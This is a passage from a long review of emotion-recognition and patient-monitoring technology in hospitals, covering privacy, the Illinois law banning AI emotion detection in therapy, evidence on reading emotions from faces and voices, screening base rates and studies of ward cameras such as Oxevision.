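These interviewees' most common concerns were about privacy, which came up in 88 of the 102 interviews, though the interviewers asked everyone about privacy, and that must have raised the number. Concerns about direct or indirect harm to patients came up in 65 interviews. Only 13 people objected that the technology reduces a person to data.

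### Where an inference can travel

When a hospital infers a patient's mood to treat her, it creates information that others would want. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues cite warnings that such data could reach insurers or employers, especially when a consumer device company controls them. Respondents in Roemmich and colleagues' study feared that misuse could affect their access to good mental healthcare. So far these harms are feared rather than documented.

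EPIC's examples of data being used beyond its original purpose come from schools. Some US schools monitored pupils' online searches, with preventing self-harm as one of the stated reasons, and ended up revealing pupils' sexual orientation or gender identity to parents and school staff. EPIC also cites a Center for Democracy and Technology report that found monitoring led to discipline more than to safety. Search monitoring is not emotion recognition, and hospitals have much stronger duties of confidentiality than schools. But these schools, too, justified collecting the information by saying it would protect the people being monitored.

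Prégent lists hospitals among the places where organisations have installed "aggression detectors", systems meant to warn of violence. In 2019 ProPublica, a news organisation, examined one that listened for aggressive voices. EPIC reports that cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off, and coughing is common on hospital wards. If the alert goes to a security guard who calls the police, a confused patient may acquire a record of aggression that no clinician assessed.

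Ordinary diagnoses also reach insurers, but critics can argue that an inferred emotion is worse, partly because the patient may not know it has been recorded. A woman who tells her psychiatrist she is depressed knows that her file now contains something sensitive, but she may not know this if software labels her from her voice. Deleting the recording would not protect her, because the label is the sensitive part. PainChek, for example, discards the scan of the face but keeps the score.

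A hospital could meet most of the objection about onward use by adopting strict rules to keep mood labels out of the main record, delete them after a few weeks and not share them. The objection is therefore a reason to limit emotion recognition tightly, but it justifies a ban only if one doubts that hospitals will follow the rules.

### What accuracy would change

Opponents often argue that the software does not work. Prégent sets this separate question aside by imagining a system that is never wrong, for any person in any culture. Several objections then disappear, because there would be no false alarms about self-harm, no mistaken diagnoses and no worse results for minority groups.

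If emotion recognition were accurate, the argument from emotional privacy would be stronger, because a patient can dismiss a wrong guess but not a correct reading. The worry about insurers and employers would also grow, because reliable labels would be more useful to them. The worry that labels will displace patients' own accounts would partly remain. Joan's doctor could learn from an accurate label that she is afraid, but not that she is afraid of the care home or what she wants him to do about it, and a doctor who thinks he already has the answer may not ask.

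The same research group's study of workplaces, also based on 395 US adults, suggests that some harms would remain even if developers fixed the errors and the bias. Ordinary people's objections may be more conditional than the philosophers'. *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (Roemmich, 2025) includes interviews with 13 US social media users about software that would detect distress in their posts and offer help. Most disliked the idea, but their attitude depended on whether the software was accurate, sensitive to context and likely to lead to a good outcome.

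Laws that restrict emotion recognition because it is unreliable could become hard to defend if the technology improves. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, and Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) attributes these restrictions largely to the poor performance of today's systems. Prégent therefore wants legislators to have another justification ready.

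### What patients could lose

Clinicians who want these tools point to how little they see of their patients. A psychiatrist may see someone for half an hour every few weeks and has to rely on what the patient remembers and is willing to say. A relapse can begin and become serious between appointments. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues cite early studies suggesting that data from phones and wearable sensors can forecast relapse in bipolar disorder and detect psychosis before it fully develops. A week's warning might allow a change of medicine at home instead of a hospital admission.

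The risk of suicide makes the case for inferring emotions more urgent. People in crisis often hide their distress, and to a worried doctor, the concealment that Prégent wants to protect may lead to the patient's death. Some of Roemmich and colleagues' respondents hoped that emotion AI would identify people at risk of harming themselves.

Other patients cannot put their feelings into words or show them on their faces, even though they are not trying to hide them. Prégent notes that nearly all research in this field aims to help people who have difficulty expressing or recognising emotions because of conditions such as autism, depression, dementia or Parkinson's disease. Some of Roemmich and colleagues' respondents thought the software could make it easier to tell a clinician about a mental health problem.

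The reply is very strong for this last group, and it fits Prégent's own theory. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face until a cheerful man looks blank. A device that helped him show amusement when he wanted to would give him more control over how others read him. It also matters who holds the result. Prégent makes a similar point with an imagined man whose smart glasses and watch track his stress. At a dinner with friends, two other guests see a notification on his phone that reads "arousal spike (87%)". Prégent would drop the notifications and let him open his own charts in private. A patient could also view her charts in private and bring to her therapist only the days she wanted to discuss.

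A private chart does not help a patient who is determined to conceal a plan to kill herself. In her case the two sides really conflict, and by Prégent's criteria the defenders of inference may win if they can show that it is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. That is hard to show at present. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues warn that developers rarely test such tools on large and varied groups of patients.

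A ban might also do less harm than its opponents fear. Software can check for signs of a bipolar relapse by tracking sleep, movement and typing, without labelling the patient's emotions. Whether this would remain lawful depends on the ban's wording.

### How Illinois wrote the view into law

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The law firm Baker Donelson, in its note *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*, calls it the first US statute to restrict AI therapy directly. The Act prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved, or "detect emotions or mental states".

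The ban on emotion detection has no exceptions. The item before it allows AI to draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it, but neither the therapist's approval nor the client's makes emotion detection lawful. The lack of a consent exception looks deliberate, because the Act has a strict consent rule for another use of AI. A therapist who wants AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session must explain its use and purpose in writing and get the client's specific, revocable agreement. A clause in general terms of use does not count as agreement.

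A House committee added the prohibition to the original bill, according to the legislature's summary of *HB1806*. The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. It does not mention the privacy of people's feelings, so Illinois has adopted the critics' conclusion without giving their reasons.

The clause also covers less of healthcare than it appears to. It applies to licensed psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, advanced practice psychiatric nurses and several similar professions, but its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. It therefore bars a psychologist at a Chicago hospital from using software to read a patient's mood during therapy, but not a psychiatrist at the same hospital. It does not cover Joan's pain app either, since her nurse is treating a broken hip. Self-help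 materials are exempt if they are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy, which probably exempts many mood-tracking apps. Violations can lead to fines of up to $10,000 each, after a hearing before the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation.

The Act does not define "detect" or "mental states", and both terms are broad when applied to therapy. AI may prepare therapy notes if the client consents. A note that the client "said she felt hopeless" only repeats her words, but if the software adds that she "appeared anxious", it has arguably detected an emotion. Using a tool to search the transcript for signs of suicidal thinking would be more likely to break the law, even if the client had asked for it. Defenders of emotion AI would most want to keep this use.

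## Whether emotions can be read from a face

Prégent sets accuracy aside by imagining software that never errs, but a hospital has to decide whether to act on labels from real software. Published accuracy figures are hard to use for that decision because each one measures agreement with an answer key, and researchers use very different keys.

Suppose Joan's mouth is turned down and a program labels her "sad". Her face may resemble photographs of people who were trying to look sad. Nurses who glance at her may agree that she looks sad. Joan may say she is sad, or a psychiatrist may interview her and diagnose depression. The label can match any one of these without matching the others. Joan may be grieving for a friend without being depressed, or she may be depressed and still smile.

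### What counts as a correct answer

To gather evidence on emotion software for health care, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, asked healthy people to make positive, negative and neutral expressions and had the program analyse them. A good result on such a test shows that the program recognises deliberate expressions. But *Faking It Isn’t Making It* points out that no felt emotion lies behind a posed face, so the program's answer can be checked only against the instruction. Patients may also pose differently from healthy volunteers. The review *Large Language Models for Depression Detection* describes an experiment in which people with depression had trouble imitating seven standard expressions.

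Developers can train software to predict how people label pictures of faces, but people disagree about the labels. If 60 of 100 raters call Joan's face sad and 40 call it tired, asking 10,000 raters would measure the split more exactly but would not remove it. Software that learned from majority answers might still report "sad" with 95 per cent confidence. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that such confidence is no evidence that the software has identified what the feeling means to the person who has it, and that this person should therefore have the final say. Inoshita allows software limited authority where raters hardly disagree, but even that seems too much for hospitals, since a patient who hides her fear well can fool every rater.

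Joan's own answer is the most direct evidence of what she feels, although she may conceal it, as she did from her daughter, and some people cannot put their feelings into words. A diagnosis is different from a feeling, and *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (Guan and Yin, 2026) also distinguishes it from a score on a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. Researchers often count a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more out of 27 as depression, but the score only suggests that someone may need a proper assessment. A clinician also considers how long the symptoms have lasted, how much they interfere with the patient's life, and whether an illness or a medicine could explain them. A program can learn to label every posed frown correctly, but a frown provides almost none of this information.

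### The 2019 review

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) makes the main scientific case against emotion software. It reviews research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and criticises the assumption that each of these emotions has its own recognisable face. Some of the five researchers had earlier designed experiments around that assumption.

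The accuracy of software that detects a scowl and reports anger depends on how likely a scowling person is to be angry. Researchers more often measure the reverse, how likely an angry person is to scowl, and the two probabilities can differ greatly. If Joan scowls whenever she is angry but also whenever she reads small print, a scowl is a poor sign that she is angry.

Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for calling a face the expression of an emotion. Reliability means that people make the face most of the time when they have the emotion, and specificity means that they rarely make it otherwise. Generalisability means that both findings hold in other studies, situations and cultures. Validity means that the person making the face really has the emotion.

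The evidence that people reliably make the expected facial expression when they feel an emotion is weak. A pooled analysis of 47 studies, with 3,599 participants, found that they made it in 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32. Both figures were better than chance.

Few studies report how often people make a face without having the emotion, so specificity is mostly unknown. One well-studied exception is the smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many psychologists had regarded as the sign of real happiness. People can produce it on purpose when they are not happy. In a study of judo fighters who had just won, only eight of 55 smiled this way, all of them while interacting with somebody. In a second group, 25 of 119 smiled this way. Whether a winner was facing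 an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. Students in several countries pose fairly similar faces for anger, fear and surprise, but these poses differ from the faces people make spontaneously. People everywhere may know the conventional faces without often making them. Observers who match a face to a word from a short list do agree strongly, but they also agree on invented emotions with made-up expressions, so the list itself must influence their choices.

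Validity is the hardest to establish. To test whether a scowl shows anger, a researcher must already know who is angry, and every way of finding out relies on the judgment of the participant, an observer or the researcher. Heart rate and other bodily measurements do not distinguish one emotion from another consistently enough to replace that judgment. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer to call these scores "agreement" rather than "accuracy". They think facial movements carry social information that depends on the person and the situation, but they object that commercial software detects movements and reports them as emotions.

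### What the replies change

Later critics mostly accept these numbers but dispute what they mean. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled the studies again. The average effect size for an emotion occurring with its predicted expression was 0.13 when only complete expressions counted and 0.23 when partial ones did too. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions.

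*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same analysis, because the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. This is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it helps a nurse very little in judging what one patient feels. A correlation of 0.30 means that the intensity of the expression accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the intensity of the feeling.

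The reply also objects that the analysis left out studies comparing the same person at different moments, an objection that matters more for hospitals. A program may detect little about a patient's emotions by comparing her face only with other people's, and rather more by comparing it with how she usually looks. Guan and Yin also think personal baselines could help if there are enough recordings to show how much a person varies on ordinary days, but a newly admitted patient has no such recordings.

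Those who hold that each emotion has a distinct facial expression say that expressions vary because people suppress what they feel, follow local rules about what to show, or have different facial muscles. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that even actors use varied faces for the same emotion, which makes these explanations look incomplete. Hospitals don't need to settle this dispute, because software that reads a frightened patient's smile as happiness is wrong whether the patient is smiling out of politeness or because fear has no single expression.

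*Mapping the Passions*, a companion piece to the 2019 review, argues that tests of six emotions and six standard faces show how well that simple scheme works, but not how much a face could reveal to software that learned from far richer data. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collecting 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported what they felt, choosing from 34 emotions.

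When the team averaged people's reactions to a video, it could predict how the video made people feel on average, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan after correction for sampling error. With a recording of only one person, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. A single American's reaction captured 14.5 per cent of the relevant variation in expression. By the team's formula, averaging ten people would capture 10 × 0.145 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.145), or about 63 per cent. A hospital could therefore learn from many faces that a procedure frightens people without being able to tell which of them were frightened. Ten recordings of Joan would not have the same effect as recordings of ten people, because her personal habits would appear in all of them.

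It is uncertain how well the study's results apply to patients. After people in a pilot said they had held back, the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, so patients' faces may reveal less. But the researchers compared each person's face with what other viewers felt, and the match might have been closer if they had used the person's own report. The lead author works for Hume AI, which sells emotion software.

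### Depression inferred from a voice

Evidence from real patients is mostly about depression, and much of it uses speech. Menne, Dörr and colleagues took a method that had worked well at one German hospital and tested it at another (*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, 2026). Several of them work for ki:elements, the company whose speech software they used.

At the university hospital in Aachen, 44 patients with major depression and 52 healthy people each told one story about a good event and one about a bad event from their lives. Trained psychologists and psychiatrists had made the diagnoses. The software measured pitch, loudness, pauses, vocabulary and many other features. The original model had an AUC of 0.93, meaning a 93% probability that it would give a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUC of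 0.5. Menne and colleagues then trained models on the Aachen recordings alone and tested them on 20 patients and 19 healthy people in Oldenburg, where the AUC was 0.63.

That figure is imprecise because the test included only 39 people, but the team could see some of what had gone wrong. When people told the bad story, shimmer, a small unsteadiness in the loudness of the voice, was higher in depressed patients than in healthy people in Aachen but lower in Oldenburg. The two hospitals recorded on different tablets, and Menne and colleagues blame recording conditions. The Oldenburg patients were also older and less severely depressed, and 27 per cent of them took antidepressants, against 68 per cent in Aachen.

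Pauses and length of speech gave more consistent results across the two sites. While telling the bad story, depressed patients paused for a total of 47 seconds and healthy people for 17. But the patients also spoke for longer, so both groups paused for about 1.5 seconds per second of speech. Much of the difference in pausing may therefore reflect the length of the stories, which could depend on how the patients understood the task or how used they were to talking about their lives with clinicians.

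Asking patients how they feel is a simpler alternative. Menne and colleagues acknowledge that speech models remain less accurate than an established questionnaire. The comparison somewhat favours the questionnaire, because the Aachen team used questionnaire scores to decide who counted as healthy. Even so, a hospital that can hand a patient a form would need a good reason to analyse her voice instead. The obvious reason is that some patients cannot or will not fill in a form, but the Oldenburg study excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, had cognitive deficits or could not consent.

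*ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports higher figures from 160 Brazilian Portuguese speakers. The researchers developed their models on one group and tested them on another, whose members had a structured diagnostic interview. The best results from seven models and several kinds of message were 92 per cent correct for women and 80 per cent for men. Choosing the best model after seeing the test results tends to overstate how well it would work on new people, and a clinic would have to choose its model beforehand.

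Both studies also compared patients with healthy people, but on a ward the software would have to tell depression from grief, pain, exhaustion and early dementia, all of which can slow or flatten speech. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) described most research in this field as small pilot studies in tightly controlled settings.

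### Depression and stress inferred from a face

Models that analyse faces can also rely on irrelevant details. Guan and Yin describe researchers who found that their depression model gave considerable weight to headsets and microphones in the picture. One filmed interview yields thousands of frames, so a large set of images may show only a few people. If frames of the same person appear in both training and testing, the model can score well by recognising that person. Some datasets use video blogs labelled for depression based on what the person says in the video, without any clinical assessment.

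Depressed patients do not always make the conventional sad face. In one study of clinical interviews, which Guan and Yin cite, patients with more severe depression moved their heads less, smiled less, and made less use of action unit 15, which pulls the corners of the mouth down and is part of that face. A fixed table of facial movements and their meanings would misread such patients, but developers still use these tables. *A dual-stream temporal attention LSTM with visual feature enhancement for depression screening*, a 2026 study of prisoners, contains one that pairs a lowered brow with "core negative emotions" and depression, and a raised cheek with happiness and "sad pain".

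*Capturing omega sign in the clinical assessment of depression by deep learning* examines a more specific feature, a fold between the eyebrows shaped like the Greek letter omega. The model performed somewhat worse on outside data, though still well, and the researchers suggest that expressions may differ subtly between ethnic groups. The person who labelled the folds knew who had been diagnosed with depression. That knowledge can influence whether a labeller sees a faint crease, and the software would then learn the same bias.

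Tests of systems that detect anxiety and distress often use an experimental task as the reference standard. One system that Guan and Yin examined scored highly at detecting stress in people doing arithmetic in front of a webcam. Stress during arithmetic is very different from an anxiety disorder, or from the fear of a patient waiting for a biopsy result. A large study of schoolchildren used questionnaires to measure anxiety and stress, and the system's scores rose after researchers filtered the data. Filtering changes which children the test covers, so the rise does not show that the software improved.

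Many newer systems combine the face with the voice and the words. This can raise the score even if the face contributes nothing, because a patient in a clinical interview may say that she cries every day and cannot sleep. Guan and Yin want developers to test the same people with and without the video. A lower average error can also be misleading. On one benchmark, adding sound to video cut the typical error in predicting depression scores from 8.0 points to 6.4, but agreement between predicted and true scores, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.120 to 0.111. A model can reduce its average error by predicting a middling score for everybody, which does not help identify the most depressed patients.

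Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, combined video of the lower face with sensors that measure muscle activity around the eyes and forehead. Their 20 volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to feel and then show the emotions in a set of photographs. The model sorted expressions into seven categories. On two people not in its training data, it scored 51 per cent on a measure that balances missed emotions against false ones, compared with 41 per cent using video alone. A standard face-analysis program, with the upper face covered, was right about 16 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. An oxygen mask or a bandage covers different parts of the face from a headset, so a hospital would need to measure their effects separately.

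Software can outperform people on some narrower tasks. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes two experiments in which volunteers either felt pain from cold or faked it. Software distinguished real from faked pain 85 per cent of the time in one experiment and 88 per cent in the other, compared with 55 and 49 per cent for human observers. Faces evidently contain information that people miss. But the researchers knew which volunteers were in pain, and the software only had to choose between two possibilities. PainChek's task is also narrower than reading emotions.

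### Patients whose faces and voices differ

Overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well a system will work on a patient who differs from the people in the test. Joan, who is 78 and has dementia, could not have joined either of the German speech studies, which had upper age limits of 55 and 65 and excluded people whose illness affected their thinking.

Age alone may matter less than one might expect. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* reports that many studies found no difference between older and younger adults' facial expressions, while some found weaker expressions in older people and others stronger ones. Illness is probably the bigger problem. Stroke, heart disease, migraine and infection can all change the face, according to *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*. If a stroke has paralysed one side of a man's face, the corner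 of his mouth may droop all day, and software trained on healthy faces could mistake this for sadness.

Parkinson's disease creates a similar risk. It can stiffen the face, so patients smile less and show less movement, as some severely depressed patients do. The software might label a cheerful patient depressed, or a clinician who has learned to ignore the label might miss real depression. Autistic patients may show feelings in ways that are rare in the training recordings. Barrett and colleagues note that teaching autistic people to recognise the standard emotional faces does not help them much in everyday life, which is unsurprising if other people seldom make those faces.

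Medicines can mislead a model during training as well as on the ward. In Aachen, two thirds of the depressed patients took antidepressants, and the healthy volunteers presumably did not. If a drug dries the mouth or slows speech, the model may learn to detect the drug instead of depression. It would then miss untreated patients, whom a hospital most wants to find, and flag people taking the same drug for nerve pain. Researchers can check for this by comparing treated and untreated patients, but they need enough of both.

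Software can also make more errors on patients of some skin tones or ethnic backgrounds with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose a test includes 180 patients with light skin, of whom the software classifies 85 per cent correctly, and 20 with dark skin, of whom it classifies 55 per cent correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 82 per cent. If only two of the 20 were depressed, that would also be too few to estimate reliably how often the software misses depression in patients with dark skin. *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms* used a model adjusted to Chinese faces, and the model's accuracy for other ethnic groups remains untested.

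Culture affects how strongly people show feelings as well as which faces they make. Cowen and colleagues found that a model from the United States did worse in Japan, and vice versa, largely because participants in Japan showed many emotions less intensely. Adjusting for each country's typical intensity removed most of the problem, but a hospital could not easily do this for a patient who grew up in one country and has lived for forty years in another. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* describes an experiment in which tens of thousands of people in six countries copied expressions and reported what these meant to them. The meanings were 63 per cent the same across countries, which leaves many chances to misread a foreign patient. Even where people agree on what an expression means, a patient making it may not feel that emotion.

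### What a positive result would mean

If a hospital used even a fairly accurate program to screen every patient for depression, most alerts would be false, as with watchlists at the door. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, and that the program detects 80 per cent of those who are (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80 per cent of those who are not (its specificity). It would flag 80 patients who are depressed and 180 who are not.

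- Depressed patients flagged: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- Other patients flagged: 900 × 0.20 = 180
- Share of positive results that are correct: 80 ÷ 260 = 31 per cent

If 100 of 1,000 patients had depression, staff would need to follow up 260 people to find 80 of them, and would miss the other 20. Of the 740 patients the test cleared, 720, or 97 per cent, would not be depressed, which is only slightly more than the 90 per cent among all patients.

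Guan and Yin give the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition:

correct share of positives = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The next table applies it to three programs. If the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93, as in Aachen, allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 85 per cent each, and an AUC of 0.63, as in Oldenburg, allows about 60 per cent each.

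| Sensitivity and specificity | 5% of patients depressed | 10% depressed | 20% depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% each | 23% of positives correct | 39% | 59% |
| 80% each | 17% | 31% | 50% |
| 60% each | 7% | 14% | 27% |

At 60 per cent, a positive result in the middle column raises the probability of depression only from 10 to 14 per cent, which would hardly justify an extra conversation with staff. A hospital that bought the program because of its results in Aachen would not notice this unless it checked the alerts against proper assessments.

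Positive results would be right more often on a psychiatric ward, where many patients are depressed, but the staff there usually already know who is depressed. The software could be useful on general wards, where depression often goes unnoticed, if a positive result led only to a nurse asking the patient about it. It would do more harm if the label went straight into the notes, since 180 people would be wrongly recorded as depressed.

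### The study that would settle the question

Hospitals need a study that compares the software's results with patients' own reports, at sites that supplied none of the training data. The developers would finalize the program and its threshold before the first recording. If a hospital wanted to adjust the threshold to its own patients, the researchers would have to test the adjusted version on another group of patients.

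In a study to test the software, staff would record patients during ordinary care, with consent, and ask them at the same moment what they felt and how strongly. For depression, a clinician who had not seen the software's result would also carry out a diagnostic interview. The researchers would count the recordings the software could not analyze, because software that works only on patients who sit still in good light might exclude the sickest. They would also compare the software with a short questionnaire and with the judgment of the nurse on duty. If it added nothing to those two, a hospital would have no reason to use it on patients who can answer questions.

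Such a study would have to be large. If one patient in ten had depression, it would need 1,000 patients to include 100 with depression, and a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent would still be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. If one patient in 20 had Parkinson's disease, the 1,000 would include about 50 people with Parkinson's, of whom perhaps five would also have depression. The researchers would therefore have to recruit extra patients with Parkinson's, facial paralysis or autism, and enough people of each skin tone, to measure the errors in each group.

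Some patients with delirium could later describe what they felt while confused, though they may remember it poorly. People with advanced dementia could not report their feelings at all, so researchers would have to rely on relatives and carers who know them well. A high score would then again mean only that the software agreed with observers.

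## Effects on patients' safety and trust

Even accurate software makes patients safer only if a nurse responds to its alerts in time. A hospital that made patients safer this way could still lose their trust, for example if they learned about a camera from another patient. Researchers studying these effects on real wards have mostly looked at cameras that measure pulse and movement in psychiatric hospitals. The evidence on software that identifies patients by face or infers their emotions comes mainly from surveys in which people imagine being patients.

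### What ward studies found about safety

*The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on surveillance technology in psychiatric hospitals up to September 2024. It covered 32 studies and rated 16 as low quality, five as medium and 11 as high. Nine studies declared a conflict of interest, such as funding from the company that sold the technology. Effects on self-harm, violence, quality of care and cost were weak or inconsistent. The review found too little evidence to conclude that the technology improves safety or saves money, though better studies might still find a benefit.

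Of the 32 studies, thirteen concern CCTV or other video, nine camera monitoring, six cameras worn by staff, and four location trackers or wearable sensors. A result for body-worn cameras is poor evidence about a bedroom camera, because staff switch a body-worn camera on during an incident, in front of the patient. Foye and colleagues counted 50 uses of body-worn cameras in 543 shift reports, and staff used them more on shifts with verbal aggression or physical restraint. Staff may be turning the cameras on because trouble has started, so this doesn't show whether cameras calm people or provoke them. Some patients hoped the footage would back up their complaints about staff, while others were reluctant to talk to a nurse wearing a camera, even when it was off.

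Krieger and colleagues studied patients on three psychiatric intensive care units in Germany, where staff had monitored about 9 per cent of patients by video. Of the patients asked about it, 44 per cent said they had understood at the time why staff were watching them, and 56 per cent said they understood four or five days later. A ward that explains its cameras only on admission will fail to inform some patients who could understand the explanation a few days later.

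All nine studies of camera monitoring in the review by Griffiths and colleagues were of Oxevision on British wards. The reviewers rated eight of them as low quality, and the same eight had conflicts of interest. The ninth, an interview study at Broadmoor Hospital, was high quality but did not measure safety. Every safety figure for Oxevision in the review comes from a low-quality study by people with an interest in the result. The figures may still be right, but no independent study has confirmed them.

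Barrera and colleagues found that patients on a men's ward had less insomnia the longer they slept in a room with the camera. The correlation was 0.40 among 35 patients. But people who enter hospital in a crisis often sleep better as they recover, with or without a camera. The patients' use of sleeping pills and sedatives did not change significantly, and neither did emergency sedation.

The most striking safety result was a 44 per cent fall in self-harm relative to comparison wards. Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2025) clarified in a *Correction* to their review that this figure was relative, and that incidents on the wards with cameras had fallen by only 22 per cent. If the relative figure is a simple ratio, incidents on the comparison wards must have risen by about 39 per cent (0.78 ÷ 1.39 = 0.56). The cameras may have prevented a similar rise, or something else may have gone wrong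 on the comparison wards.

Buckley and colleagues, in one of the eight studies with conflicts, assumed that incidents would fall by 44 per cent when they modelled what the cameras would save the NHS. Their starting rate works out at about 49 incidents a year on a 16-bed ward that is 90 per cent full. A 44 per cent fall would prevent about 22 of them, and a 22 per cent fall about 11.

In the model, the cameras cost £29,457 a year for an average acute ward and save £122,891. About £103,000 of that saving, or 84 per cent, comes from staff spending fewer hours on one-to-one observation, when a staff member stays with a single patient. Only £12,578 comes from reduced self-harm. Oxevision's supporters describe it as an addition to ordinary care, and Griffiths and colleagues could not see how that fits with the aim of cutting costs. Some patients would be glad not to have someone constantly with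 them, while others would lose the person they talk to, but the model counts both as the same saving.

The result most relevant to Joan is a 48 per cent reduction in night-time bedroom falls, which Buckley and colleagues reported from two older people's wards in one trust. The plausible range was 16 to 88 per cent. A camera that alerts staff when Joan is getting out of bed could well prevent a fall, since she may not remember to call for help. But the study compared the wards before and after the cameras arrived, so other improvements in the same months could account for some of the reduction.

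### What patients at Broadmoor said

Dewa, Broyd and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in southern England, for *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (2023). All of Broadmoor's patients are detained under the Mental Health Act, and most of the patients interviewed said they had no choice about how staff watched them.

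Most of the patients preferred the camera to in-person checks. For these checks, staff came to the bedroom windows every 15 minutes and, at night, shone a light in to make sure people were breathing, which woke them up. Some patients felt safer knowing somebody would step in if their health got worse, and one wanted the system in the bathroom too. Others disliked being watched all the time and called it "big brother syndrome".

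The camera also changed how patients behaved. Some slept under the covers, got changed in the bathroom or masturbated in the shower, and one worried that staff had seen him praying. Staff and patients also described people blocking the camera with wet tissue, particularly when they were new to the hospital. These changes to the men's daily lives are stronger evidence of lost privacy than a survey answer. They also matter for safety, because a patient who goes to the bathroom for privacy spends more time out of view of Oxevision, which does not film there.

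All the patients had some mistaken belief about the system. Some thought staff could not see them, and others thought it measured their blood pressure. Some had heard about it in a group discussion, some had heard one-to-one from a patient representative, and some had taught themselves, one of them by talking to other patients. Most had stopped paying attention to the camera but felt that nothing they said would get it removed. A hospital could easily mistake this acceptance for agreement.

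The interviews probably understate patients' objections. The patients who complained tended to be newer to Broadmoor, but the 12 interviewed had been there for nearly three years on average, and none was on an admission ward. The team also excluded patients who lacked capacity, were not fluent in English or might have harmed the interviewers.

Several people talked about a patient who had died in his room while Oxevision was in use. One patient took the death as proof that the system had failed, and another thought the man had been in a blind spot. A nurse said the recording had helped to establish when he died. These accounts show that patients judge the system by its most serious failure, but not whether a working alert would have saved him. Some patients also described a lack of trust between patients and staff, which they didn't blame on the camera alone. High-security hospitals had that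 problem long before they had Oxevision.

In *Surveillance is not safety*, Porter and Edwards, who write as survivors of mental health services, welcomed research into patients' views but objected that the study left out important facts about the system's safety and legality. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) defended the study in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”*.

The critics said that the team had not sought ethical approval. The team replied that the Health Research Authority's decision tool had classed the project as an evaluation of an existing service, not research. All the participants had agreed to be interviewed. This answers the complaint about the interviews, but the project counted as a service evaluation only because the cameras were already running, and the men had not had a choice about the cameras.

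The critics also objected to a passage in which staff said they reassured patients that the camera was not recording them all the time, when in fact it records continuously. The team replied that it had to report what staff told it. That is fair, but the original paper did not correct the reassurance, and a patient who believed it would have misunderstood what the camera does.

Their remaining dispute was about a possible trial. Porter and Edwards thought the paper recommended testing the camera as a replacement for in-person checks. The team denied this, and had only suggested a small study comparing Oxevision with and without the checks. But the camera would replace the checks for one group in that study, so the critics were right to worry about those patients. The team also had a good reason to suggest the study, because the checks were ruining people's sleep.

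### A camera compared with a person in the room

Patients' views of a camera depend partly on the alternative, which in general hospitals may be a staff member sitting by the bed of someone likely to fall. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a 2026 review, describes a survey by Cournan and colleagues in which patients and families found remote video less intrusive than an observer in the room. In the same survey, 91 per cent of staff thought it unobtrusive, but the report does not give the number who answered.

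People in these hospitals worried less about privacy because the system could not record, staff or patients could ask for a privacy screen during washing and dressing, and the images did not show who the patient was. One hospital's cameras had a light that showed patients when the privacy mode was on. Patients monitored by Oxevision have complained that they cannot tell when somebody is looking, and a light might solve part of that problem cheaply. Hospitals differed on whether they required consent to the video. Some doubted that the consent process meant much, since patients at risk of falling often cannot give informed consent.

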